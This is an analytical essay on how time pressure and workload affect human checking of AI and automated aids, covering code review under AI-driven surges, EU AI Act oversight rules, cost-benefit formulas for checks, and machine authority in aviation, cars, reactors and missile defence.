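Both groups of staff worked faster at first when their load rose. When the porters' load was 20% higher, their trips were about 3% faster. When the surgical unit's load was 10% higher, patients' stays were about 20% shorter, a difference of more than two days. But porters slowed down after about four hours of unusually heavy work, and surgical patients stayed about six hours longer after a week at just 1% above the usual load.

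Small changes in working speed matter a great deal when a team is near capacity. If a team at 95% utilisation works 10% faster, its utilisation (ρ) drops to 86%, and ρ/(1 − ρ) falls from 19 to about 6. If tiredness later makes each case take 5% longer than normal, utilisation reaches 99.75% and the factor rises to 399. A real queue would take a long time to get that bad, but a team that copes well on the first day of a surge may still fall far behind in the second week.

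The evidence suggests that quality suffers more from long overwork than from a busy moment. Kc and Terwiesch found no significant link between load during a patient's stay and death in hospital. But patients admitted after a week of load ten percentage points above normal had about 42% higher odds of dying there. That estimate is very imprecise (the data are compatible with anything from 7% to 90%), and the researchers could only infer tiredness from the number of patients. High load also led to earlier discharges, which were associated with slightly more deaths within 30 days (fewer than one extra per thousand patients). Nobody had recorded the porters' mistakes, such as taking a patient to the wrong place, so the study cannot show whether they made more when they hurried.

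None of these workers were checking a machine. *Physician Workload and Hospital Reimbursement* (Powell, Savin and Savva, 2012) offers a closer parallel in its study of how fully doctors in a trauma department documented their cases. As the discharging doctor's workload rose, the share of patients with a "high-severity" status fell substantially, even after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. That status brings the hospital 47.8% more money on average. Presumably, busy doctors still treated their patients but cut back on the paperwork that would have justified the higher payment. Checking an AI's recommendation resembles this paperwork because waiting patients don't notice when either is cut short.

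### Do people cut their checks by the right amount?

*Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun, 2013) reached a conclusion much like Bartolucci and Vivo's well before generative AI. It also uses a mathematical model and contains no hospital data. In the model, a diagnostician can run one imperfect test after another while other people wait. Her best policy is to keep testing while her belief about the case stays within a certain range, which narrows as the queue grows.

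An investigator with a long enough queue should sometimes decide against the test results. Suppose 10% of insurance claims are fraudulent, and a test that is right 80% of the time marks a claim as fraud. The chance that the claim is fraudulent is then only about 31%. An investigator with time to spare would test again, but one with a long queue might do better to pay the claim.

Laboratory experiments suggest that people adjust too little. *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* tested a model of this kind and found participants "insufficiently sensitive to congestion". They stopped testing too soon when few cases were waiting and too late when many were, so their accuracy was lower and their queues were longer than under the best policy. If checkers at work behave this way, a surge will cause more delay and fewer missed errors than Bartolucci and Vivo's model predicts, and some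 of the errors people blame on surges will date from quiet periods.

### Patent applications and software patches

Generative AI can itself cause a surge by making it easy to produce things that other people must check. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. The trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting. One month's figures cannot establish a trend, and the number of filings does not show how examiners coped.

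Naito cites a study of promotions that reduce the hours a patent examiner gets for each application. After such a promotion, examiners searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. A promotion also changes other things about the job, but this is unusually direct evidence that professional checkers become more lenient when they have less time for each case.

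Software patches can arrive in a surge and under deadline pressure. Installing a security patch at once may break something, but testing it first leaves the organisation open to attack for longer. When many patches arrive together, testing one also delays the others.

### Twice the code and no more reversals

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* gives the most detailed account of a surge in checking, at a software company that appeared to handle it well. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 code changes between January 2024 and April 2026. Changes per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. Across the company, the number of changes rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

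| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment doubled. A silent approval may follow a careful reading, but people are unlikely to have read twice as much code as closely as before. Because the total number of changes grew so much, the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

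Still, the share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. On Bartolucci and Vivo's account, it should have risen, because less review leads to more rework. The AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or many of the earlier human reviews may have found few problems. Automated tests, where a company has them, also catch faults that reviewers miss.

Counting reversals misses several kinds of harm, however. Developers often repair a faulty change by adding another one instead of reversing it. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, while all changes grew 1.8-fold. The researchers had no records of the faults, so they cannot tell whether the extra fixes addressed old faults or new ones. Fixes were not unusually common in the two weeks after an AI-written change, though the researchers consider that measure coarse.

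Changes are also reversed soon or not at all, because they become difficult to undo once other code depends on them. A security flaw may stay hidden until long after the study ended. Code that works but is hard to maintain never shows up as a reversal, and neither does the loss of what reviewers used to learn from reading their colleagues' work, which they may need when something breaks. The study is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence that the missing reviews were unnecessary. The company was also an unusually favourable setting, with generous AI budgets and many new projects.

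Code review has thinned too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People consistently reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, but the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per line had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for the others. The drop for human-written code is consistent with both kinds of code competing for the same reviewers, but comments per line could also have fallen because changes have become longer.

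### What European law requires of human overseers

Lawmakers have made human checking a central safeguard in the EU's AI Act. Article 14 of the Act covers *high-risk* systems, a category that includes AI for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, in the wording that INNOQ's *Article 14* reproduces. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and watch for faults. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, they must also be able to:

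- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Paragraph 5 of *Article 14* sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people from biometric data. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

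These rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them, partly because the technical standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which the National Law Review says include medical devices.

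Article 14 does not specify how many cases one overseer may handle or how long each should take. An organisation could train its overseers, warn them about automation bias and give them a stop button, and still send them a case every 20 seconds. It is unclear whether that would count as effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes setting a clear standard for "effective" as an unsolved problem.

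Naito argues that review of this kind becomes nominal once cases consistently need more time than the reviewers have. Suppose a team has 200 hours a month and receives 1,000 cases that need ten minutes each. The work takes 167 hours, which the team can manage. If cases multiply by 2.7, as Japan's patent applications did, the work takes 450 hours. Somebody still has to sign for every case, but the team can only check 44% of them properly or give each one less than four and a half minutes.

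If the caseload keeps growing by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. Halving the growth rate roughly doubles the time left, so Naito favours limits on how much material enters review. The calculation assumes that the growth rate stays the same and that review capacity does not compound as well. The second assumption could fail if AI tools made reviewers faster every year and people could trust those tools without checking them.

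"Nominal" is also too strong a word for the checking some overloaded teams do. A team that can properly check 44% of its cases may still catch most of the serious errors if it can tell which cases to choose. Naito limits the argument to fields where anyone can submit material, mistakes do serious harm and no mechanical test can establish whether an output is correct. Patent offices, courts and scientific journals fit that description. The argument does not apply to code that a test can fully verify. It also does not apply to diagnosis by a hospital's own staff, because cheaper AI does not create more patients.

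## When a check is worth the time it takes

A check is worth making if the improvement in the decision outweighs the harm from the delay. This applies both to an overloaded team that can properly check only 44% of its cases and has to decide which ones, and to a pilot who has five seconds to respond to an alert and has to decide whether to check it at all.

Let A be the aid's accuracy, the share of cases in which its answer is right. A person who spends time t on a check corrects a share c(t) of the aid's errors, but also overturns a share f(t) of its right answers. The check therefore changes accuracy by (1 − A)·c(t) − A·f(t). If every error does the same harm L, the check pays when:

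L·[(1 − A)·c(t) − A·f(t)] > cost of delay

Here are three cases with invented numbers, before any cost of delay:

| | A | c | f | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Right answers overturned | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried check | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 60 | 18 | +4.2 points |
| Hurried check | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 20 | 45 | −2.5 points |
| Hurried check, harder cases | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 60 | 35 | +2.5 points |

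Hurrying turns a useful check into a harmful one in the second row. In the third row the person checks just as badly, but the surge has brought cases that are harder for the aid, so there are more errors to find and the check helps again. Time pressure alone therefore does not settle whether a person should check. (Cases that are hard for the aid may also be hard for the person. If c fell below about 12% in the third row, the gain would disappear.)

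The gain is zero when A equals c/(c + f), which is 80% for the hurried person and about 97% for the unhurried one. If A is above about 97%, even an unhurried check by this person makes the results worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recommends that regulators set standards for how often reviewers detect errors and intervene, instead of only requiring a human to be present. Such standards would come close to specifying c and f, provided someone measures both at the pace reviewers really work.

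### How long to check, and who decides

Bartolucci and Vivo calculate that delay during a surge does harm by holding up the queue. When the pressure comes from a deadline instead, delay may do almost no harm until the time to act runs out.

A short check can be worse than none. Suppose the hurried check in the table takes 10 seconds and the unhurried one 40, and that c and f improve steadily in between. With an aid that is right 90% of the time, any check that takes between 10 and about 21 seconds lowers accuracy. A team with an average of 20 seconds per case would lose 0.3 points of accuracy by spending 20 seconds on every case, but would gain 2.1 points by spending 40 seconds on a random half and accepting the aid's answers on the rest. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, short checks don't lower accuracy, because reviewers never spoil a correct draft.

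A short check works better when it fully tests something small, such as whether one figure is right, than when it gives a hasty impression of a whole case, which settles very little. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer that could look up one line of a company's financial statement at a time to find errors planted in AI drafts. When told the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but individual reviews did not follow the gradual pattern that theory predicted, and the reviewer used partial checks too little. A single lookup would have beaten both a full check and no check, by less than a minute per draft when 2% of drafts had errors and by about four minutes at 5%.

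The person who decides whether to check an AI's work may not bear the harm if it is wrong. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (L. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI, or give it to an AI and check the result. In one illustrative setting, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Compared with success, failure leaves the worker 14 units worse off and the institution 26, and the institution counts only 30% of the worker's effort as a loss to itself.

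Suppose doing the task by hand takes 2.5 units of effort and the worker is too poor at finding errors for checking to be worthwhile. If the worker passes the task to the AI, the worker saves 2.5 units and loses 1.4 to extra failures, which is a net gain. The institution saves 0.75 units but loses 2.6, so it ends up worse off even though the worker is neither biased nor mistaken about the AI.

Such changes can be abrupt because every task the worker hands over brings the same gain or loss, so it is best to hand over all of them or none. In this example, the worker would do everything by hand if that took 1.3 units of effort per task and would hand everything over if it took 1.5. If time pressure makes effort weigh more heavily, a small increase in pressure could lead a worker who had seemed settled on doing every task by hand to hand them all over.

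### Unequal harms

Errors rarely do equal harm. Let L₁ be the harm when the aid's wrong answer stands, and L₂ the harm when the person overturns a right one. The check then pays when:

(1 − A)·c·L₁ − A·f·L₂ > cost of delay

The hurried check of the 90% accurate aid corrects 20 errors per 1,000 cases but changes 45 right answers to wrong ones. Leaving aside any harm from delay, the check is worthwhile if L₁, the loss from leaving one of the aid's errors uncorrected, is more than 2.25 times L₂, the loss from changing a right answer to a wrong one.

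For a triage nurse, the ratio depends on what the aid recommends. If it recommends that a patient can wait, accepting a wrong recommendation may mean missing a heart attack, while overturning a right one only moves someone up the queue. If it recommends urgent care, the harms are reversed. Suppose a missed emergency is ten times as bad as needless priority, and the aid and the nurse are equally accurate in both situations. Per 1,000 recommendations of each kind, hurried checks of "can wait" prevent a net 155 units of harm, while hurried checks of "urgent" cause a net 430. The nurse should therefore question "can wait" recommendations and accept "urgent" ones. But the luggage-screening experiment suggests that hurried people cut short their checks of all-clears in particular.

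Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, apply similar reasoning to a choice between a person and a machine. Their criterion uses each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and the probability p that a failure has really happened. If right decisions count as zero, the expected loss for either one is:

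p × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

Suppose the machine misses 1% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of normal cases, while the person misses 10% and raises a false alarm in 1%. A miss counts as a loss of 100 and a false alarm as a loss of 1. If 1% of cases are real failures, the expected loss per case is 0.06 for the machine and 0.11 for the person. If only 0.1% are real failures, it is 0.05 for the machine and 0.02 for the person. The person becomes the better choice, even though neither's error rates have changed, because false alarms account for more of the expected loss when failures are rare. Time pressure would affect this calculation by changing the error rates, most likely the person's.

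### Actions that nobody can undo

The harm from an error also depends on whether someone can reverse the action. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI models that build, defend and test software, treats reversibility as the most important criterion for how far to automate an action. If an organisation can undo an action quickly, a mistake leaves it with only the repair work and any harm done in the meantime. It can then let the aid act at once and check afterwards, so the check does not delay the action. For example, a security team might let software block a suspicious account immediately and have a person review the block within the hour.

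An irreversible action has to be checked before it is taken. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents withhold actions when they should, points out that an agent cannot repair such a mistake by admitting it later. Sometimes the reason to stop appears only after the agent has begun using its tools, so a single check at the start may come too early.

If there is too little time for a check, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* leaves only two options: letting the machine act without approval or not automating the action.

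### Adding a safe default

A safe default gives the person or the aid an option besides accepting the recommendation or choosing a different answer. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) describes an AI agent that can act, refer the decision to a human supervisor, or abort. In its model, referring and aborting each give up a fixed amount of potential benefit but remove the risk of a catastrophe. This assumption understates the risk, since a hurried supervisor may approve the same bad action, and doing nothing can be catastrophic in situations like a medical emergency.

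Suppose a wrong action does 100 units of harm, the safe default always does 20, and the aid is right 90% of the time. With the hurried checker from before, the expected harm per case, before the cost of delay, is:

| Arrangement | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| The aid acts alone | 10 |
| The person replaces rejected answers with their own | 12.5 |
| The person sends rejected answers to the safe default | 9.3 |
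| Every case goes to the safe default | 20 |

A hurried check does harm when the person can substitute their own answer, but helps slightly when they can only stop the action. Wrongly stopping a good action does 20 units of harm instead of 100. The person also only has to notice that something is wrong, not work out the right answer, so they may catch a larger share of errors than the table assumes. If the default did less than about 8.6 units of harm, using it every time would be best.

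Someone has to choose the default before the pressure starts. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines the default as the available action that commits the outside world to the least while preserving the intent. For a payment, that might mean preparing the transfer without sending it. The definition requires the parties to fix the default in advance, so that an operator cannot pick a convenient one after seeing what the intended action would cost. Fixing it in advance also saves a hurried person the time of looking for one.

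### An accuracy measured on a quiet day

Organisations usually measure an aid's accuracy (A) in calm conditions, but a surge can change the mix of cases. Suppose an aid was right 90% of the time when tested in a quiet month, and there is an even chance that a surge will reduce this to 60%. Based on the quiet-month figure, a hurried check would be expected to lower accuracy by 2.5 points, but based on 75%, the average of the two possibilities, it would be expected to raise accuracy by 1.25 points.

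Because the gain is linear in A, an organisation that must choose one policy in advance needs to know only the average value of A. If it could find out which situation it was in, it could check only when the aid was doing badly, which would double the average gain to 2.5 points.

Counting corrections is a poor way to judge how well a check works. Naito points out that institutions see and respond to only the errors that reviewers detect. In calm conditions, the aid makes 100 errors per 1,000 cases and unhurried reviewers correct 60. In the surge, with harder cases, it makes 300 and hurried reviewers again correct 60. A manager who counts corrections would see no change, although missed errors have risen from 40 to 240.

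A better method is to check a random sample carefully even during the surge. With 50 cases, the estimate of A will typically be off by four to seven percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish 90% from 60% but not 82% from 78%. At four minutes per case, however, checking the sample takes more than three hours, and a short surge may be over by then.

Researchers have worked on making such samples smaller. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) develops a method for choosing, as evidence accumulates, whether to ask an AI, ask a human, pass an AI-scored item to a human, or stop. It covers the case where the AI's accuracy is unknown and must be estimated from items that both AI and humans have judged. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, 2026) divides a fixed number of human checks among tasks while learning which tasks are hard for the AI. It matched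 the precision of an even division with up to 22.7% fewer checks in one comparison and 4.5% fewer in another. Both methods produce estimates about many cases together, so they can help an organisation set a policy but cannot help a pilot determine whether a particular alert is false.

### An engine failure during takeoff

The value of human judgment can also disappear within seconds. During takeoff, an airliner accelerates toward a speed called V1, which depends on its weight, the length of the runway and other conditions. If an engine fails below V1, the standard rule is to stop. Once the aircraft has reached V1, the pilot should take off and make an emergency landing, because the aircraft may no longer be able to stop on the runway.

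Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, notes that after an engine-failure alert during takeoff, pilots have only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide, and begin to stop. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure. In Inagaki's model, the pilot may judge the alert true, judge it false, or hesitate. A wrong or late decision can lead to an unnecessary stop, a takeoff that forces the crew to dump fuel and return, or a runway overrun.

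Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, compares the expected losses in four phases:

| When the alert comes | Who can begin to stop by V1 | Who has the lower expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | Pilot or machine | Pilot |
| Nearer V1 | Machine, or a pilot who does not hesitate | Depends on the situation |
| Almost at V1 | Machine only | Depends on the situation |
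| Too close to V1 for anyone to stop in time | Nobody | Machine |

Far below V1, the pilot has time to recognise a false alert and avoid an unnecessary stop. In the last phase, continuing is right whether the alert is true or false, so the pilot gains nothing by checking the machine's decision to continue, and could run off the runway by overturning it. Inagaki concluded in 2000 that the decision should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot.

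Showing pilots the right action may not ensure that they take it in time. An "Engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "continue" after it, and pilots can misjudge which applies. Inagaki therefore proposed showing "Go" or "Abort". In the model, this makes the pilot's expected loss equal to the machine's in the last phase, so the pilot might be able to keep authority throughout. In a flight-simulator experiment, the new display helped people decide correctly, but some aircraft still overran the runway when the pilot had full authority. None did when the computer could take over and continue the takeoff.

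The model's losses include an emergency landing, but not an aircraft that leaves the ground and cannot fly. This gap matters for the argument about authority because, if damage made flight impossible, a pilot who stopped after V1 and accepted an overrun might save lives, while a machine following the rule would take off.

### Who should have the last word

Unforeseen damage of that kind is one reason to keep people in command. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a set of design principles written at NASA, Billings (1991) argues that automation should remain subordinate to pilots because they are ultimately responsible for safety and the law gives them almost unlimited authority to fulfil that responsibility. Billings also argues that people can reason about situations designers never imagined, and cites the catastrophic engine failure of a United Airlines DC-10 in 1989 as an example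 of how unpredictably aircraft can fail. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) likewise argues that complex systems need human experience and judgment because no designer can foresee every possibility. An FAA design standard prohibits automated systems from removing the user from command.

Inagaki replies that it is unwise to assume without careful analysis that a human must always have final authority. He cites Rouse, an early researcher on adaptive aids, who observed that people have the least attention for managing an aid when they most need its help. Someone with enough time to instruct and monitor the aid could probably do the task alone.

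Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compare a warning with automatic braking when a car's computer detects that the vehicle ahead is braking hard and the driver is not. A warning prevents a crash only if the computer reads the road correctly, reads the driver correctly, and the driver then responds in time. Automatic braking requires only the first two. If the three probabilities are 95%, 99% and 80%, a warning prevents 75% of such crashes and automatic braking prevents 94%.

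Both systems mistake a safe road for an emergency equally often, but a false warning only annoys the driver, while needless braking may cause a rear-end collision. Suppose the computer makes this mistake ten times for every real emergency. Automatic braking prevents 0.19 more crashes per emergency than warnings do, but it also brakes needlessly about ten times. If false warnings do no harm, automatic braking is better only if each needless braking does less than about 2% of the harm of a crash. Inagaki and Sheridan's model therefore supports machine authority only for a computer that rarely makes this mistake.

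The two sides disagree less than their principles suggest. Billings accepts that designers must automate tasks too urgent for people to perform effectively, and allows automation to take command in predefined situations if pilots can easily override it. The last phase of the takeoff problem is such a situation. The two sides still disagree about the override, because a pilot who can overrule the automation after V1 can also cause the overrun it is meant to prevent.

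Inagaki and Sheridan report simulator experiments in which drivers readily accepted automatic braking but were reluctant to accept a system that blocked a lane change they wanted to make. They suggest making the steering wheel stiffer while still letting the driver turn it with more force. This keeps the driver in command but allows some crashes that a complete block would have prevented.

One advantage of Billings's principle is that it names one person who must answer for the outcome. Professor Amy Pritchett, quoted in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, says that people cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome, yet designers expect them to watch complex systems and take over instantly, which they do badly. Inagaki and Sheridan argue that it may be unwise to blame an operator who had extremely little time just because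 that person formally held all the authority. Naming a pilot who had one second to act as the person responsible does little to prevent the next accident if another pilot would have done the same.

Giving a machine authority moves the decision to the people who wrote, tested and approved its rule. They had months to think about it, so it is fairer to hold them to account, but there may be many of them in several organisations, and each can blame the others. Their mistakes also spread further, since a bad rule can fail in the same way on every aircraft that uses it. Billings wants automation to be able to justify its actions to the pilot, but recognises that there may be no time for this when an aircraft is about to hit the ground or another aircraft. In those cases, pilots must already understand and accept the rules the machine will follow. Before the flight, an airline that gives a machine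 final authority after V1 would therefore have to settle exactly when the machine takes over, whether the pilot can overrule it, and who is accountable for the result.

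## Giving the machine more authority when people cannot respond in time

In the takeoff analysis, the machine clearly had the advantage only once it was too late to stop. Engineers have built several systems for moments when a person cannot respond in time or might not respond at all.

| System | Time for a person to respond | What triggers it | What it may do | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
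| Ground-collision avoidance in fighters | Almost none by the time it acts | The last safe escape path is about to disappear | Roll upright, pull up, return control | The pilot |
| Collision avoidance linked to an airliner's autopilot | 5 seconds | Another aircraft on course to come too close | Climb or descend | The pilots, by disconnecting the autopilot |
| Automatic emergency braking | A few seconds at most | An imminent crash and too little braking | Brake | Usually the driver, by steering or accelerating |
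| Emergency autoland | Minutes | A button, or signs that the pilot cannot fly | Fly to an airport and land | The pilot |
| Nuclear safety systems | Often 30 minutes | Readings outside fixed limits | Shut down and cool the reactor | The operators, within limits that vary by design |
| Missile defence | Seconds to about a minute | An object that the system classifies as a threat | Fire an interceptor | The operator |

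### Pulling a fighter away from the ground

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, focused on a target or unconscious from a hard turn. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up at once, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) explains that the computer warns the pilot to pull up when the aircraft is running out of room to avoid the ground. If the pilot does not respond hard enough, the computer takes control and flies the escape manoeuvre. The pilot gets control back afterwards and, according to Defence Blog, can also override the system.

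The designers made the system act late on purpose, because fighter pilots often fly low and dive steeply, and they would probably switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Waiting also removes the difficult task of diagnosing whether the pilot is unconscious, distracted or lost, because by then the same manoeuvre is right in every case.

According to Air Combat Command, the part of the US Air Force that runs its fighter units, testers flew 103 flights before the system entered service and recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If a system has no failures in n independent trials, its true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 1,670 trials, that limit is 0.18%, or one failure in about 560 recoveries. The testers chose the conditions, so the rate in combat could be higher. The count also covers only whether the aircraft recovered when it needed to,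 not how often the system would interrupt a pilot who was in no danger.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The company makes the aircraft, and any such count depends on judging what would have happened without the system. That judgment is easy in some cases. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who was unconscious when the system pulled his F-16 away from the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions. These collisions cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, so the system could prevent about 74% of those deaths overall if the causes of death stay the same.

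Airliners also have a ground-warning system, but the crew must carry out the manoeuvre. Inagaki gives the final warning time as 20 to 30 seconds, which is usually enough for a pilot to pull up, and an airliner has a second pilot if the first does not react.

### Two aircraft that have to agree

The collision-avoidance system on airliners announces instructions such as "Climb, climb" but leaves the manoeuvre to the pilots. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft carrying this system collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. An air traffic controller had noticed late that a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were at the same height on crossing paths, and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the aircraft's systems instructed the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The cargo crew followed its system and the Russian crew followed the controller,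 so both aircraft descended.

Inagaki points out that the two systems coordinate their advice, so a pilot who does the opposite of what the system advises can cause a collision even if the other crew manoeuvres correctly. In most of the cases so far where a person overruled an aid, the worst result was the person's own error, but here the override also made the other aircraft's response dangerous. The Russian crew had about half a minute and no way to know that the controller could not see the advice on the crew's screen.

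International rules now tell crews to follow the system when its advice conflicts with a controller's instructions. Engineers also improved the software's ability to reverse its advice when one aircraft is not following it. Airbus then linked the system to the autopilot, first on the A380 in 2009. If the autopilot is on, it flies the climb or descent while the pilots watch, and they can disconnect it. This avoids slow, excessive or opposite responses from a startled crew, and makes each aircraft fly the maneuver that the other aircraft's advice is based on.

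The Überlingen collision would very probably not have happened if both aircraft had had such a link and both crews had left it engaged. But mid-air collisions between airliners are too rare for accident records to show how much the link helps, so the case for it depends on simulations and on recordings of how pilots respond to real alerts.

An override can also be dangerous if it is unclear whether the pilot or the computer is flying. In 1994, a pilot approaching Nagoya accidentally told the autopilot to abandon the landing, then tried to land anyway without cancelling the command. Inagaki describes how the pilot pushed the nose down while the autopilot, treating this as a disturbance, pushed it up more strongly. The aircraft stalled and crashed. The pilot could have overridden the autopilot, but only through a particular procedure, which he did not follow. Auto GCAS, by contrast, has a dedicated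 override control on the stick.

### Brakes that do not wait for the driver

A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react at 50 km/h travels about 21 metres before touching the brake. Inagaki notes that a collision warning may come only a few seconds before the crash, and that designers cannot assume drivers have a pilot's training. Both points favour letting the car brake by itself.

Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, used police reports in a 2017 study to compare warnings alone with warnings plus automatic braking. Cars with only a warning ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often than similar cars without one. The reduction was 50% for cars that also braked automatically. The direction of this difference agrees with Inagaki and Sheridan's model of warnings and automatic braking.

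Automatic braking has also improved. In a 2025 analysis, a partnership of carmakers and the US road-safety regulator found that it cut rear-end crashes by 46% in models from 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in models from 2021 to 2023. These figures come from ordinary traffic, so differences between drivers may affect them, but the number of crashes is large and several studies agree.

Automatic braking systems also sometimes brake when they shouldn't. The regulator has investigated complaints that Honda and Tesla cars braked hard for no reason, and some owners reported being hit from behind. People are more likely to notice these false alarms than those from a nuclear safety system or a missile battery. Drivers also report them, so engineers can learn the error rate quickly.

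### The aircraft that landed itself

Garmin's Autoland takes over a small aircraft when the pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start automatically if it detects signs of incapacity. It then chooses an airport, announces the plan by radio, lands and stops on the runway. King Air Magazine reports that more than 1,700 aircraft carry it.

Garmin Autoland was first used outside tests and demonstrations on 20 December 2025, on a King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers. The cabin lost pressure at 23,000 feet, where people without extra oxygen can think clearly for only minutes. According to Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test*, the system activated automatically, and the pilots chose to monitor it because flying conditions were complex. The aircraft landed safely near Denver.

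AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) makes clear that neither pilot was incapacitated, although the system's radio messages announced that the pilot was. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* reports the operator's explanation that the crew left Autoland engaged as a "conservative judgment". The system's action was reasonable even though its message was wrong. The two conscious pilots could have disconnected it at any moment, and landing at a nearby airport is a sensible response to a loss of pressure whether or not the crew is well.

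A single landing is very weak evidence of reliability, since a system that failed half the time would have had an even chance of the same result. Most of the evidence still comes from the tests regulators required before certifying the system. The event also shows that a machine can have authority without competing with the crew for control. The pilots had several minutes, so they could hand over the flying, watch what the machine did and keep the option of taking over.

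### Thirty minutes without an operator

The nuclear industry uses automation to give people time to think. In many countries, reactor safety systems must be designed to work without any operator action for a fixed period after a fault, often 30 minutes. When sensors show that pressure, temperature or another measurement has passed a set limit, the system shuts down the reactor and starts emergency cooling. Operators use the time to find out what went wrong.

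Suppose operators need 20 minutes to diagnose a fault. If they had to act within 5 minutes, the ratio of time required to time available would be 4, and they would have to guess. If they had 30 minutes, the ratio would be 0.67. The automation takes the early actions, which are much the same for many different faults, and leaves people the later ones, which depend on the fault. Some newer designs extend the time operators have before they must act to 72 hours by using gravity and natural circulation to move cooling water.

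The rule does not stop operators from acting too soon. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes after the fault. Within a few more minutes, operators had cut back the flow because a misleading reading suggested that the reactor had too much water. It had too little, and about half the core melted. The operators had the authority to override the automatic system, which had responded correctly, and they did so based on the kind of quick diagnosis that the rule is meant to make unnecessary. Since then, training and procedures have put much more emphasis on keeping the cooling running until operators have confirmed that it is safe to reduce it.

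Reactor accidents have been so rare that it is hard to learn from them how often these systems work when needed. Plants therefore test pumps, valves and sensors regularly and use the results to estimate how likely each is to fail. They also install several copies, so that one faulty sensor cannot cause or prevent a shutdown.

### Missile defence and Directive 3000.09

A missile defence system must follow a fast object, predict its path and launch an interceptor, sometimes against several objects at once. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that involving a person slows this down and makes interception less likely. Doing nothing may let a missile hit a ship or a base full of people.

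The US Department of Defense sets its rules for autonomy in weapons in Directive 3000.09. Under its definition, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on, with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon selects its own targets while a person watches and can intervene.

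The senior review that the Department of Defense waives for supervised systems against time-critical or saturation attacks requires approval from three officials before development and from three again before use. The exemption is narrow, because the system must also be defending either a fixed installation with people in it or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board. (A separate exemption lets supervised systems defend uncrewed vehicles.)

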